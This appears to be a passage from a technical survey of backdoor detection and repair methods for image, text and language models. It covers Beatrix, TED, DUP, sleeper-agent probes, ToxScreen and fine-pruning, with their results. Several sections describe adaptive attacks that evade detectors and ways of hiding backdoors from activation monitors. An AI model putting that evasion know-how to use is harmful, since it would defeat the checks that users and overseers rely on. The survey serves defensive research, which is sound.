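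Let *a_ik* be the activation of channel *i* at position *k* in the image. Beatrix computes a Gram matrix, which has one entry for each pair of channels:

G^p_ij = ( Σ_k a_ik^p · a_jk^p )^(1/p)

For *p* = 1, a Gram entry is large when both channels respond strongly at the same positions. Higher powers give more weight to the strongest responses. Suppose two channels have activations (2, 0) and (2, 0) across two positions in one image, and (2, 0) and (0, 2) in another. Each channel has the same average in both images, but the Gram entry for the pair is 4 in the first and 0 in the second. A detector that averages each channel would miss this difference.

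Beatrix computes these matrices for powers 1 to *P* and joins their distinct entries into one long vector. A layer with 512 channels gives about 525,000 entries when *P* is 4. For each class and each entry, the defender calculates the median over the trusted images and the MAD, the typical distance from it. The normal range runs from 10 MADs below the median to 10 above. An entry *s* inside the range contributes nothing to the suspicion score. Outside it, the contribution is the relative excess:

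(min − s) / min if s is too low, or (s − max) / max if s is too high

The score is the average contribution over all entries. Because Beatrix treats each entry separately, it doesn't have to invert a large covariance matrix. It also doesn't assume that the features are Gaussian, an assumption that about 60% of them failed to meet in a test by Ma and colleagues.

To set the threshold, the defender repeatedly holds out some trusted images, calculates the normal ranges from the others, and scores the held-out ones. A threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores rejects about 5% of clean inputs.

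Beatrix can also identify the target class once enough inputs have accumulated. It divides the inputs assigned to each class into those it flagged and those it accepted, and compares the two groups with a statistic called regularised maximum mean discrepancy (RMMD). A kernel function maps each group to a mean, μ_P or μ_Q, in a space where the mean reflects the whole distribution. The statistic is

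R = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² − λ_P‖μ_P‖² − λ_Q‖μ_Q‖²

The last two terms make the comparison more reliable for small or unequal groups. If a class is clean, its flagged inputs are false alarms and should resemble its other inputs. Beatrix flags a class when its *R* is an outlier among all classes, using the same rule as SCAn.

### How Beatrix compares with earlier detectors

Ma and colleagues compared this class test with Activation Clustering, SCAn and Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger for every class and flags a class whose trigger is unusually small. They trained one model with a dynamic trigger for each possible target class, 43 on GTSRB (traffic signs) and ten on CIFAR-10, and four times as many models with fixed triggers. The table gives F1 scores for identifying target classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of target classes flagged) and precision (the share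 of flagged classes that are targets).

| Detector | GTSRB, fixed | GTSRB, dynamic | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 75.4% | 12.4% | 66.7% | 30.8% |
| Activation Clustering | 92.5% | 11.1% | 79.1% | 42.1% |
| SCAn | 96.2% | 36.9% | 91.4% | 47.1% |
| Beatrix | 96.8% | 91.1% | 92.7% | 90.9% |

Beatrix's advantage over SCAn comes almost entirely from dynamic triggers. Against fixed triggers, it was at most 1.3 points better. Activation Clustering still flagged 74.4% of the target classes in the dynamic GTSRB models, but only 6% of the classes it flagged were targets.

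The abstract gives 36.9% as the best earlier result against dynamic triggers, which is SCAn's score on GTSRB. MNTD, which trains a classifier to recognise backdoored models, reached 69.4% in the same experiments. But it only detects whether a model has a backdoor, so its score is not directly comparable with the scores of methods that must also identify the class.

Beatrix did even better on single inputs. On 4,000 test images, half of them with dynamic triggers, its F1 score was 99.8% on GTSRB and 97.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.3% and 33.0% for SCAn.

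The standard trusted set held 30 images per class. Beatrix could still identify the target class with eight, and it tolerated up to five triggered images among the 30. With *P* = 4, Beatrix took about 35 microseconds per image on one graphics card, while SCAn took 13.6 seconds because it refits its model for every input.

An all-to-all attack defeats the rule for flagging classes, as it does in SCAn, because it leaves no clean classes to set the median. Ma and colleagues found that most raw *R* values were still much larger than those of clean classes in other models, but a defender could use this difference only with a reference value from a model known to be similar.

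Ma and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker controls training and adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for differences between the Gram matrices of triggered and clean images. The last column gives the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that Beatrix detected while rejecting 1% of clean ones.

| λ | Clean accuracy | ASR | Triggered images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.7% | 98.1% | 87.2% |
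| 0.1 | 91.8% | 96.2% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 85.1% | 14.0% |

At λ = 1, the attack ruins the model before it fully defeats the detector, as Ma and colleagues emphasise. They describe the decline in detection up to λ = 0.5 as slight, but at that setting Beatrix misses almost half of the triggered images. Clean accuracy is then about four percentage points lower than with the original dynamic attack. On GTSRB, Beatrix still caught 93.6% of triggered images at the same setting.

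Guo and colleagues, who developed CCA-UD, report that Beatrix failed in their experiments when representations had more than about 9,000 dimensions. They attribute this to the inner products in the Gram matrix, which become less informative in high dimensions. The matrix also grows with the square of the number of channels. If each of 9,216 numbers counts as a separate channel, every power adds about 42 million entries, and Beatrix must estimate a normal range for each entry from a handful of trusted images.

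### TED and the path through the layers

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, designed an attack called SSDT to defeat detectors based on distances in one layer. SSDT combines dynamic triggers with the source-specific design of TaCT. The attacker trains the classifier and the trigger generator together. The classifier is trained to assign an image from one source class to the target class when the image carries the trigger generated for it. It is also trained to label images from other classes correctly, even with a trigger, and to do the same for any image carrying a trigger made for another image. On CIFAR-10, SSDT had an ASR of 98.4% and a clean accuracy of 93.7%.

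Their detector, TED, follows an input through the whole network. A patched plane still looks like a plane to the early layers and has to move towards the birds at some later point, whereas a real bird should have other birds nearby throughout. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Store the activations of *m* trusted images per class at every convolutional layer.
2. Run the new input through the network and note the predicted class.
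3. At each layer, sort all trusted images by their distance from the input.
4. Record the rank of the nearest trusted image that belongs to the predicted class.
5. Compare the resulting list of ranks with the lists that trusted images produce.

With 20 trusted images in each of ten classes, a patched plane might have ranks 25, 30, 18, 6, 1, while a real bird might have 3, 2, 1, 1, 1. Ranks make the layers comparable. A distance of 10 may be large in one layer and small in another, but a rank of 25 out of 200 means the same in both. TED fits a PCA model to the trusted images' lists of ranks and flags lists that deviate from it. By default, it sets the threshold so that 5% of the trusted images count as outliers.

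The table gives the results on SSDT. Mo and colleagues count flagging a triggered image as a false alarm if the image comes from a class that the attack does not affect, since the model classifies it correctly.

| Dataset | Measure | TED | Beatrix | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Successful triggered images caught | 100% | 90.0% | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Harmless triggered images flagged | 4.0% | 46.7% | 5.0% |
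| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary images flagged | 5.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| GTSRB | Successful triggered images caught | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| GTSRB | Harmless triggered images flagged | 0.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% |
| GTSRB | Ordinary images flagged | 4.6% | 4.1% | 5.0% |

Beatrix looks worse in this comparison partly because of that definition. It flagged few ordinary images, and most of its false alarms were images that did carry a trigger. Those alarms might be useful to a defender who wants to know whether someone is attacking the system. TED is more useful for rejecting only the inputs that the model misclassifies.

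TED was not clearly better than other defences against simpler attacks. Under the ordinary dynamic attack, it caught 91.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99.0% for Beatrix. Under TaCT, TED rejected 0.75% of clean images when it caught 95% of triggered ones, compared with 0.47% for SCAn.

Mo and colleagues tried to defeat TED with three training penalties that pull triggered activations towards those of the target class, either near the end of the network or in its first layers. All three failed on handwritten digits, where TED had an AUROC of 0.99. An attacker cannot optimise the ranks directly, because a small change in an activation usually leaves them unchanged. They also relabelled clean images from the source class as the target class, so that triggered images would lie near images with that label. This worked only when the relabelled images made up more than 20% of the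 class, which also reduced the model's accuracy on that class. *TED-LaST* (2025) nevertheless identifies attacks that distort the neighbourhood structure as a weakness of TED, and proposes a more robust version.

### Fewer trusted images

TED ranks trusted images by their distance from the input but discards the distances themselves. A triggered image may therefore lie far from every trusted image and still get the best possible rank, if the nearest trusted image is a bird. The problem grows as the trusted set shrinks, because fewer other images could be nearer than the closest bird.

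*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a distance limit to prevent this. At each layer, the defender finds the half of each class's trusted images that are nearest to the input. The limit is the largest distance between any two images in the same class's half, across all classes. If the input is further than this from its nearest trusted bird, TED++ gives it the worst possible rank. Otherwise, the input keeps its ordinary rank.

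The table gives the average AUROC over nine attacks on a ResNet-18, including BadNets, Blended, WaNet, TaCT and SSDT.

| Trusted images per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, GTSRB | TED++, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

TED++ does better on average throughout, but individual results are noisy. TED's AUROC against WaNet on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.756 to 0.965 when the trusted set fell from ten images per class to five, where TED++ scored 0.917. On Tiny-ImageNet with five images per class, TED++ averaged 0.892 over four attacks, but its AUROC against SSDT was only 0.792.

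Le and colleagues' results for TED also conflict with those of Mo and colleagues. With 20 trusted images per class on CIFAR-10, Le and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.743 under TaCT, whereas Mo and colleagues reported almost perfect detection with a trusted set of the same size. Mo and colleagues used the network from the original TaCT experiments instead of a ResNet-18, and TED's performance may depend on the architecture. Both groups found that TED detects SSDT well with 20 trusted images per class.

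TED++ can work without trusted images for some classes. If the model predicts one of those classes, the defender substitutes the model's most confident prediction among the classes that do have trusted images. With trusted images missing for 40% of the classes, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.967 to 0.880.

### Reconstruction error

The last step of TED++ is an example of a more general idea, which is to learn a compressed description of clean data and flag whatever it describes badly. Let *R(x)* be the list of ranks for an input, and let the columns of *U* be the main directions in which the trusted lists vary. TED++ projects the list onto these directions and measures what is lost:

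e(x) = ‖R(x) − UUᵀR(x)‖²

An autoencoder does the same with a neural network. An encoder *E* compresses a vector of activations *h* to a few numbers, and a decoder *D* tries to restore the original. The defender trains both on trusted activations only and uses the reconstruction error as the suspicion score:

e(h) = ‖h − D(E(h))‖²

If *E* and *D* are linear, the best solution keeps the same directions as PCA. Non-linear autoencoders can also fit clean activations that lie along a curve. Researchers tested these autoencoders on language models in 2026, alongside Mahalanobis distance and TED.

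The two-axis example shows when this score differs from the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the linear version compresses each representation to its position along the natural axis. The average clean image has an error of 1, and a trigger that moves images by 6 along the shift axis raises the error by 36. If the trigger moves images along the natural axis instead, the compressed description preserves that movement and the error does not change. The Mahalanobis distance would still register 18. An autoencoder therefore detects new kinds of variation better than extreme values of a familiar kind. Making it larger does not solve this problem, since a flexible autoencoder may learn to reconstruct triggered activations too.

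### Text classifiers

The same approaches also work for text classifiers, where the trigger may be a rare word, a fixed sentence, or a style of writing. DAN, which Sishuo Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures how far an input's features lie from the distribution of clean texts at every layer and combines the distances into one score. BadActs, which Yi and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns each neuron's normal range from clean texts and counts how many neurons fall outside their range for a given input. Beatrix also uses normal ranges, but it applies them to pairs of channels and measures how far each value falls outside its range.

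Mo and colleagues compared TED with DAN on a BERT language model that detects toxic tweets. The attacker changed only the vector for one trigger word. TED and DAN each caught between 92% and 95% of the triggered tweets. TED wrongly rejected 21% of clean tweets in one version of the attack and 19% in the other, compared with 30% and 21% for DAN. Either detector would be hard to use in practice because it would block about a fifth or more of ordinary messages. Ma and colleagues obtained better results with Beatrix on toxic comments, though against different attacks. At a false positive rate of 5%, Beatrix caught 89.8% of texts in which the attacker swapped characters for lookalikes and 75.2% of texts that ended with a machine-written sentence.

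Hu, Ding and colleagues argue in *DUP* that the statistics in DAN and BadActs are too coarse. DAN includes every layer, although clean and triggered texts overlap in some layers and separate in others. BadActs reduces thousands of activations to a count. Either summary could hide a small but consistent deviation. Neither method measures how the features change from one layer to the next.

Their own detector uses the three layers in which clean texts of different classes separate best, and computes a Mahalanobis distance in each. It then subtracts the features of each layer from those of the next and collects the differences in a matrix. If *s₁, s₂, …* are the singular values of this matrix, with *s₁* the largest, the second part of the score is

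s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

A high value means the features move through the network mostly in one direction, which Hu and colleagues regard as a likely effect of a trigger. They standardise the two parts and take a weighted average.

The detectors were tested on BERT, BART, and a LLaMA and a Qwen model with about three billion parameters each. The attacks used a rare word, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and a biblical style as triggers, and poisoned 20% of the training set. The table gives averages over three datasets.

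| Detector | AUROC | Triggered texts accepted | Clean texts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 0.841 | 48.4% | 17.6% |
| BadActs | 0.946 | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Detector in DUP | 0.981 | 6.3% | 5.9% |

The results support the objection more clearly for DAN, whose AUROC against a rare-word trigger in film reviews fell from 0.910 on BERT to 0.622 on LLaMA. BadActs usually ranked texts well but failed at the chosen threshold. On BART, for example, its AUROC against the same trigger was 0.946, yet it accepted 80.9% of triggered texts while rejecting 4.6% of clean ones. Most triggered texts must have scored above most clean texts but just below the most unusual few per cent of clean ones, so the count was useful but the threshold was too strict.

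These figures come from the developers of a competing method. Their detector also did poorly in some settings, accepting 44.0% of triggered film reviews when the trigger was a sentence structure and the model was BERT.

### Language models that generate text

A model that writes free text has no predicted class, so a defender cannot check whether an input resembles trusted examples of that class. The defender can instead look for a sign of the behaviour the attacker wants, as Anthropic did in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). The sleeper agents were language models that Anthropic had deliberately backdoored. Some wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but added security holes if it gave 2024.

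The probe was a single direction in the activations of a middle layer. To find it, the researchers gave the model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted the activations for "no" from those for "yes":

w = h(yes) − h(no)

They then scored each new prompt by *w · h*, using the activations just before the model began its answer. The best probes separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not, with an AUROC above 0.99. Unlike Parekh's linear probe, which needed labelled triggered examples, these probes needed neither the trigger nor any example of the harmful output.

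The result shows that a general question about danger could expose these models' representation of the planted behaviour. Anthropic had trained the backdoors into the models itself, and its researchers cautioned that this training might have made the signal unusually clear. The probe would also be a poor choice for detecting behaviour that the model does not represent as dangerous, such as a slight bias in favour of a product.

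In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about directions of this kind, though they studied a different task. They built about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and tested whether a defender could recover the trigger. The attackers poisoned between 1% and 10% of the training examples to stop the model refusing harmful requests, make it label harmful prompts as safe, make its answers negative, or turn it against a named person. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data, clean copy of the model, or example of the trigger.

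The most successful method tried candidate triggers directly. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by ASR. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. These results overstate what a real defender could do, because the researchers had added the planted trigger to the candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. Three methods that searched for a trigger with gradients never found it. They found jailbreaks, which are strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons.

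A high ASR alone could not distinguish a trigger from a jailbreak. In one LLaMA model with eight billion parameters, the median random token already had an ASR of 53% against the model's refusals. Hughes and colleagues therefore added a test based on activations and weights. Let *d* be the direction associated with refusal and *B = h · d* the strength of the refusal signal. They measured how strongly changes to the input affect the gradient of *B* with respect to the weights θ:

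M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

The largest singular value of *M*, written σ₁, measures the strength of this link. For each candidate *c*, they computed

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

Planted triggers usually reduced σ₁ sharply, while most jailbreaks did not. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that directions in the representations do not recover backdoors, because a backdoor's direction often differs from the direction of the behaviour it causes. This does not refute Anthropic's result, because Anthropic's probe scored prompts that already contained the trigger, whereas a defender in ToxScreen has to find the trigger first. Hughes and colleagues did not test using a probe to screen incoming prompts, so their results on 800 models do not show how often such a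 probe would work.

Researchers tried to hide backdoors from detectors that look for changes in a model's activations on clean inputs by penalising, during training, any difference between the backdoored model and the original on clean prompts. Attacks that made answers negative still had an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 68%, excluding an eight-billion-parameter model that this training ruined. For attacks on refusals, the penalty reduced the average ASR from about 39% to 9%. Because the penalty applies only to clean prompts, it does not by itself bring triggered activations closer to clean ones. Detectors such as Mahalanobis distance and TED rely on the difference between triggered and clean activations.

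### What the defender has to supply

The table summarises the requirements of each method, using the settings from the experiments where they are known.

| Method | Trusted data | Layers | Work per input | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Over a million images for ImageNet | Penultimate | One distance per class | Accepts 95% of clean inputs |
| Beatrix | 30 images per class, sometimes 8 | One | Gram matrices, about 35 microseconds | Percentile of clean scores |
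| TED | 20 images per class on CIFAR-10 | All convolutional layers | Distance to every trusted image at each layer | Rejects 5% of trusted images |
| TED++ | 2 to 20 images per class | Many | As for TED, plus a distance limit | Set on trusted images |
| Autoencoder | Enough to train a second network | Defender's choice | One pass through the autoencoder | Percentile of clean errors |
| DAN | Clean texts | All | One distance calculation per layer | About 5% false alarms intended |
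| BadActs | Clean texts | Individual neurons | Comparison with each neuron's range | About 5% false alarms intended |
| Anthropic's probe | Answered questions, plus clean prompts for a threshold | One | One dot product | Defender's choice |

All of these defences process the input through the model once, which the user would do anyway, but the amount of additional computation varies. For TED on CIFAR-10, 200 trusted images and 17 layers mean 3,400 distance calculations per input. With 20 images for each of 1,000 classes, the same network would require 340,000. Mo and colleagues expect TED to be faster than Beatrix because its features are simpler, but they give no running times. They found that TED usually remained more than 90% accurate when it used only a random selection of the convolutional layers, which would reduce the computation. In a network with only four layers, however, TED needed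 the other types of layer as well, and adding them raised its AUROC from 0.742 to 0.985 against one attack.

Setting the threshold may require more trusted data than building the detector. With five images per class, a defender on CIFAR-10 has only 50 images. Each is 2% of the trusted set, so the defender cannot tell which threshold would give a false positive rate of 1%. With 30 per class, that threshold depends on the three most unusual images out of 300.

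A defender can extrapolate by assuming a shape for the distribution of clean scores. Mo and colleagues tried this with TED, flagging only inputs whose scores were more than four standard deviations from the mean. On CIFAR-10, the rule caught 92.4% of images with an SSDT trigger and rejected 0.7% of clean images on a model without a backdoor. If the scores followed a Gaussian distribution, fewer than one clean image in 10,000 would lie that far out, so a defender who assumed one would have underestimated the false alarm rate in this test by a factor of at least 70.

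## Removing a backdoor by changing the model's features

A detector that rejects triggered inputs leaves the backdoor in the model, and some systems cannot refuse an input. A self-driving car, for example, still has to classify a stop sign that has a trigger on it. Repair methods change the model, or its activations as it runs, so that the model again classifies a plane image containing the trigger as a plane.

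The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which trains the model a little further on a small trusted set. Its weakness is that the trusted images contain no trigger, so the backdoor causes no errors on them and they provide little training signal for removing it. Repair methods differ mainly in how they change the parts of the model that fine-tuning on clean data would leave alone.

### Pruning the neurons that stay quiet

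In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) assumed that clean and triggered inputs activate different neurons. A network usually has more capacity than its task requires, and a backdoor can use the spare capacity. In a face-recognition network whose backdoor trigger was a pair of sunglasses, they found neurons that responded to the sunglasses but hardly at all to clean faces.

The defender needs the model and a trusted set, and proceeds as follows:

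1. Run the trusted inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. A "neuron" here is a whole channel.
2. Remove the neurons one by one, starting with the quietest.
3. Stop when accuracy on trusted inputs falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on the trusted inputs.

The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changes. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so removing them lowers the ASR. Clean accuracy drops once the defender starts removing neurons that the task needs. In tests on faces, speech and traffic signs, the ASR collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the neurons had been removed. The defender cannot see when this happens, but pruning until clean accuracy had dropped by about 4% lowered the ASR from 77% to 13% on speech and from 99% to 0% on faces.

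Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it. In an attack built by Liu and colleagues, the attacker trains a clean network, prunes its quiet neurons, and trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain. The attacker then restores the pruned neurons as decoys, with their biases set low enough to keep them quiet. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first. In face recognition, clean accuracy was already below 23% by the time the attack success rate fell. The same neurons can serve both the clean task and the backdoor, so the original assumption holds for only some backdoors.

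Fine-tuning should compensate for this weakness. Gradient descent updates only the weights of neurons that some training input activates, so fine-tuning on clean inputs updates a backdoor neuron that they also use, but not one that they don't activate. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after each defence.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
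| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, so its "attack success rate" (ASR) is the proportion of the network's accuracy that is lost when the trigger is present. The speech results do not fully fit the explanation, because fine-tuning alone was less effective against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary one.

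Fine-pruning did much worse in a later test. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, applied it to a small residual network, using clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Across six attacks it left an average ASR of 67.0%, compared with 37.4% for fine-tuning alone, and giving it more clean data hardly helped. They suggest that the last convolutional layer had so few neurons that clean and backdoor functions were mixed together. They pruned only until clean accuracy matched that of their own method, so a different stopping point might have given a different result.

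### Matching the attention maps of a fine-tuned copy

Li and colleagues proposed Neural Attention Distillation (NAD). The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on the trusted set and keeps this copy fixed as a "teacher". The original network, the "student", then trains on the same images to classify them correctly and match the teacher's attention maps.

An attention map records how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image, whichever channel the response comes from. If *F_i* is the activation map of channel *i*, the version that worked best is

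A(F) = Σ_i |F_i|²

with the square taken separately at each position. For a given layer, the loss compares the teacher's map with the student's after dividing each by its length:

L_NAD = ‖ A(F_T) / ‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S) / ‖A(F_S)‖ ‖

The division removes differences in overall strength, so only the pattern counts. The student minimises

L = classification loss + β Σ_layers L_NAD

where the sum covers the ends of the network's three main groups of layers, and β sets the weight of the matching.

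NAD is based on the assumption that fine-tuning has already weakened the trigger's influence on the teacher's features, and that matching attention maps passes on and strengthens this effect. Li and colleagues argue that comparing channels individually would not work, because clean images barely activate the backdoor channels. An attention map combines all the channels, so matching it also corrects the backdoor channels. In a test against BadNets, matching raw activations left an ASR of 98.4%, compared with 3.8% for attention maps.

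The experiment supports the choice of attention maps, but the explanation can only apply to channels that respond at least weakly to clean images. The derivative of *F_i*² is 2*F_i*, which is zero when the activation is zero, so a channel that clean images never activate gets no correction through the squared map.

In the original experiments on neural attention distillation (NAD), attackers poisoned 5% to 10% of the training set, and the defender had clean data equal to 5% of it. NAD lowered the average attack success rate over six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, while accuracy on clean inputs fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, the attack success rate after NAD was 35.9%.

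Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do. They suggest that defenders instead raise β until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. The defender also has to stop training early, because a student that trains for too long starts to copy what is left of the teacher's backdoor.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, found that NAD still left a non-negligible ASR and lowered accuracy. They attribute this to NAD comparing only attention features of the same order. Their alternative also matches relations between features of different orders, and reduced the ASR by up to 94.85% more than NAD. NAD failed most seriously in later tests with less poison in the training data.

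### Trapping the backdoor in a part that can be replaced

Fine-pruning and NAD have to find or weaken a backdoor that may have spread through the whole network. *Trap and Replace* (Wang, Hong et al., 2022) instead tries to control where the backdoor forms. It is for a defender who trains a model on untrusted data and also has a small set of trusted data.

The defender divides the network into a large "stem", which extracts features, and a small classification head. During training, a second head tries to reconstruct the input image from the stem's output. The training loss is

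L = L_class + λ₁ L_rec, where L_rec = ‖x̂ − x‖ + λ₂ TV(x̂)

Here *x* is the image and *x̂* is its reconstruction. The total variation TV(*x̂*) penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. After training, the defender discards the reconstruction head, resets the classification head to random weights, and trains it on the trusted set while keeping the stem fixed.

The assumption is that a trigger is an easy shortcut to the label, whereas reconstruction needs detailed visual features. If the stem has to preserve enough of a patched plane to redraw it, it is less likely to represent the plane as a bird. The shortcut should therefore form in the classification head, which isn't trained to reconstruct images. Wang and colleagues plotted the stem's features for an attack that made the model classify cars as planes. The poisoned cars lay among the planes after ordinary training, but among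 the clean cars after training with reconstruction.

Both stages are necessary. Against an attack with an almost invisible trigger, the full method reduced the attack success rate to 0.7%. Replacing the head without the reconstruction task left the rate at 99.99%, and using the reconstruction task with the old head left it at 99.96%.

The size of the head also matters. The table shows the results for the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, using a network with 14 layers.

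| Layers in the replaced head | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 75.0% |

A head with a single linear layer was too small to trap the backdoor, so the backdoor formed in the stem. A five-layer head trapped it, but the trusted set was too small to retrain that many layers well. A defender can measure the loss of accuracy but not the attack success rate (ASR), so they cannot easily tell whether the head is too small.

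With three layers, the method lowered the average ASR across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.0% to 4.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 82.9%. On traffic signs, the ASR fell to 1.4% and accuracy dropped by about one point. Both tests used trusted sets equal to 5% of the training data. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, with a trusted set of 10%, the ASR fell to 6.2%. The method cannot repair a downloaded model, because the defender must have the poisoned training set and control the training.

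### Making the features move

Wang and colleagues poisoned between 5% and 20% of the training set. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) showed that such high rates can make repair look easier than it is. Min, Qin and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning and linear probing, which retrains only the final linear layer. When attackers poisoned at least 10% of CIFAR-10, linear probing reduced the ASR to below 5% for all four attacks. When they poisoned 1%, it left BadNets with an ASR of 100%.

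Plots of the features suggest why. When the Blended attack poisoned 10% of the training set, triggered images formed a separate group from clean images of the target class. At 1%, the two groups overlapped. A new linear layer can assign separate groups to different classes, but it has little chance of telling a triggered plane from a bird when their features are almost the same. Latent separability therefore matters to some repair methods as well as to detectors.

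Min and colleagues then tried two variations that force larger changes. Both start by resetting the final layer to random weights. "FT-init" trains the whole network, while "FE-tuning" freezes the random final layer and trains only the feature extractor. The table gives averages over four attacks on CIFAR-10, each at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5% of the training set.

| Method | Final layer | Feature extractor | ASR | Clean accuracy |
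|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Original | Original | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Linear probing | Retrained | Frozen | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Fine-tuning | Retrained | Retrained | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| FT-init | Reset, then retrained | Retrained | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| FE-tuning | Reset, then frozen | Retrained | 15.1% | 91.8% |

FE-tuning removes most of the backdoor because the features have to adapt to a random final layer unrelated to the old one. This also lowers accuracy, because a random layer is a poor classifier to adapt to.

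Feature shift tuning (FST) tries to keep the benefit without the cost. The defender resets the final layer, trains the whole network on trusted data, and minimises

classification loss + α⟨w, w₀⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

where *w₀* contains the attacker's final-layer weights and *w* the new ones. With the lengths fixed, the inner product depends only on the angle θ between them:

⟨w, w₀⟩ = ‖w₀‖² cos θ

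Minimising the penalty turns the new weights away from the old ones. The constraint prevents training from lowering the penalty indefinitely by making the weights larger. To be classified as birds, clean bird images must now move to a new part of feature space, and the classification loss moves them there. The training set has no patched planes, so no term in the loss moves them too. FST assumes that they do not move with the birds, but the loss does not guarantee this, since an extractor that moved both together would satisfy it equally well.

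The assumption held up well in practice. The attackers poisoned at most 5% of the training set. The defender had trusted data equal to 2% of the training set on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 5% on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 0.5% | 94.1% | 93.1% |
| GTSRB | 82.1% | 0.4% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95.4% | 0.2% | 85.2% | 79.7% |

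FST took 10 to 15 passes through the trusted data, and Min and colleagues report good results on CIFAR-10 with as few as 50 trusted images. It also lowered the ASR from 83.0% to 1.4% for an attack that Qi and colleagues designed to suppress latent separation. This makes sense because FST does not need the groups to be separate at the start.

FST's main known drawback is lower accuracy on harder tasks, with a loss of 5.5 percentage points on Tiny-ImageNet. Min and colleagues also set α separately for each dataset, from 0.2 on CIFAR-10 down to 0.001 on Tiny-ImageNet. FST's advantage over I-BAU, an earlier defence that trains the model against simulated triggers, is smaller than they state. They give I-BAU an average ASR of 54.5% on CIFAR-10, but its 19 individual results average about 21%.

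### Penalising movement towards the target class

FST moves the features without specifying a direction to avoid. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loss that specifies one. The method, PGBD, assumes that a trigger moves an image from its own class towards the target class. Triggered images only have to move in roughly that direction, and don't have to form a cluster or reach the middle of the target class.

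The defender needs the backdoored model, a trusted set of about 5% of the training data, and the target class, which Neural Cleanse can usually infer. The defender first computes a prototype *P_c* for each class, which is roughly the mean activation of its trusted images. The direction from class *c* to the target class *t* is

V_c = P_t − P_c

During fine-tuning, each image *x* of class *c* has a squared distance from its own prototype, with a gradient that points away from the prototype:

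L_p = ‖f(x) − P_c‖²

∇L_p = 2(f(x) − P_c)

Here the gradient is with respect to the activation *f(x)*. PGBD penalises the cosine of the angle between this gradient and the direction to the target:

L = classification loss + λ cos(∇L_p, V_c)

Suppose the prototype for planes is at (0, 0) and the one for birds is at (6, 0). For a clean plane at (1, 1), the cosine between its deviation from the plane prototype and the direction to the bird prototype is 0.71. For a plane at (−1, 1), it is −0.71. Training favours the second position. Amula and colleagues expect the network to rely less on features that move a plane towards the birds, including those that the trigger uses, even though the trusted images contain no trigger.

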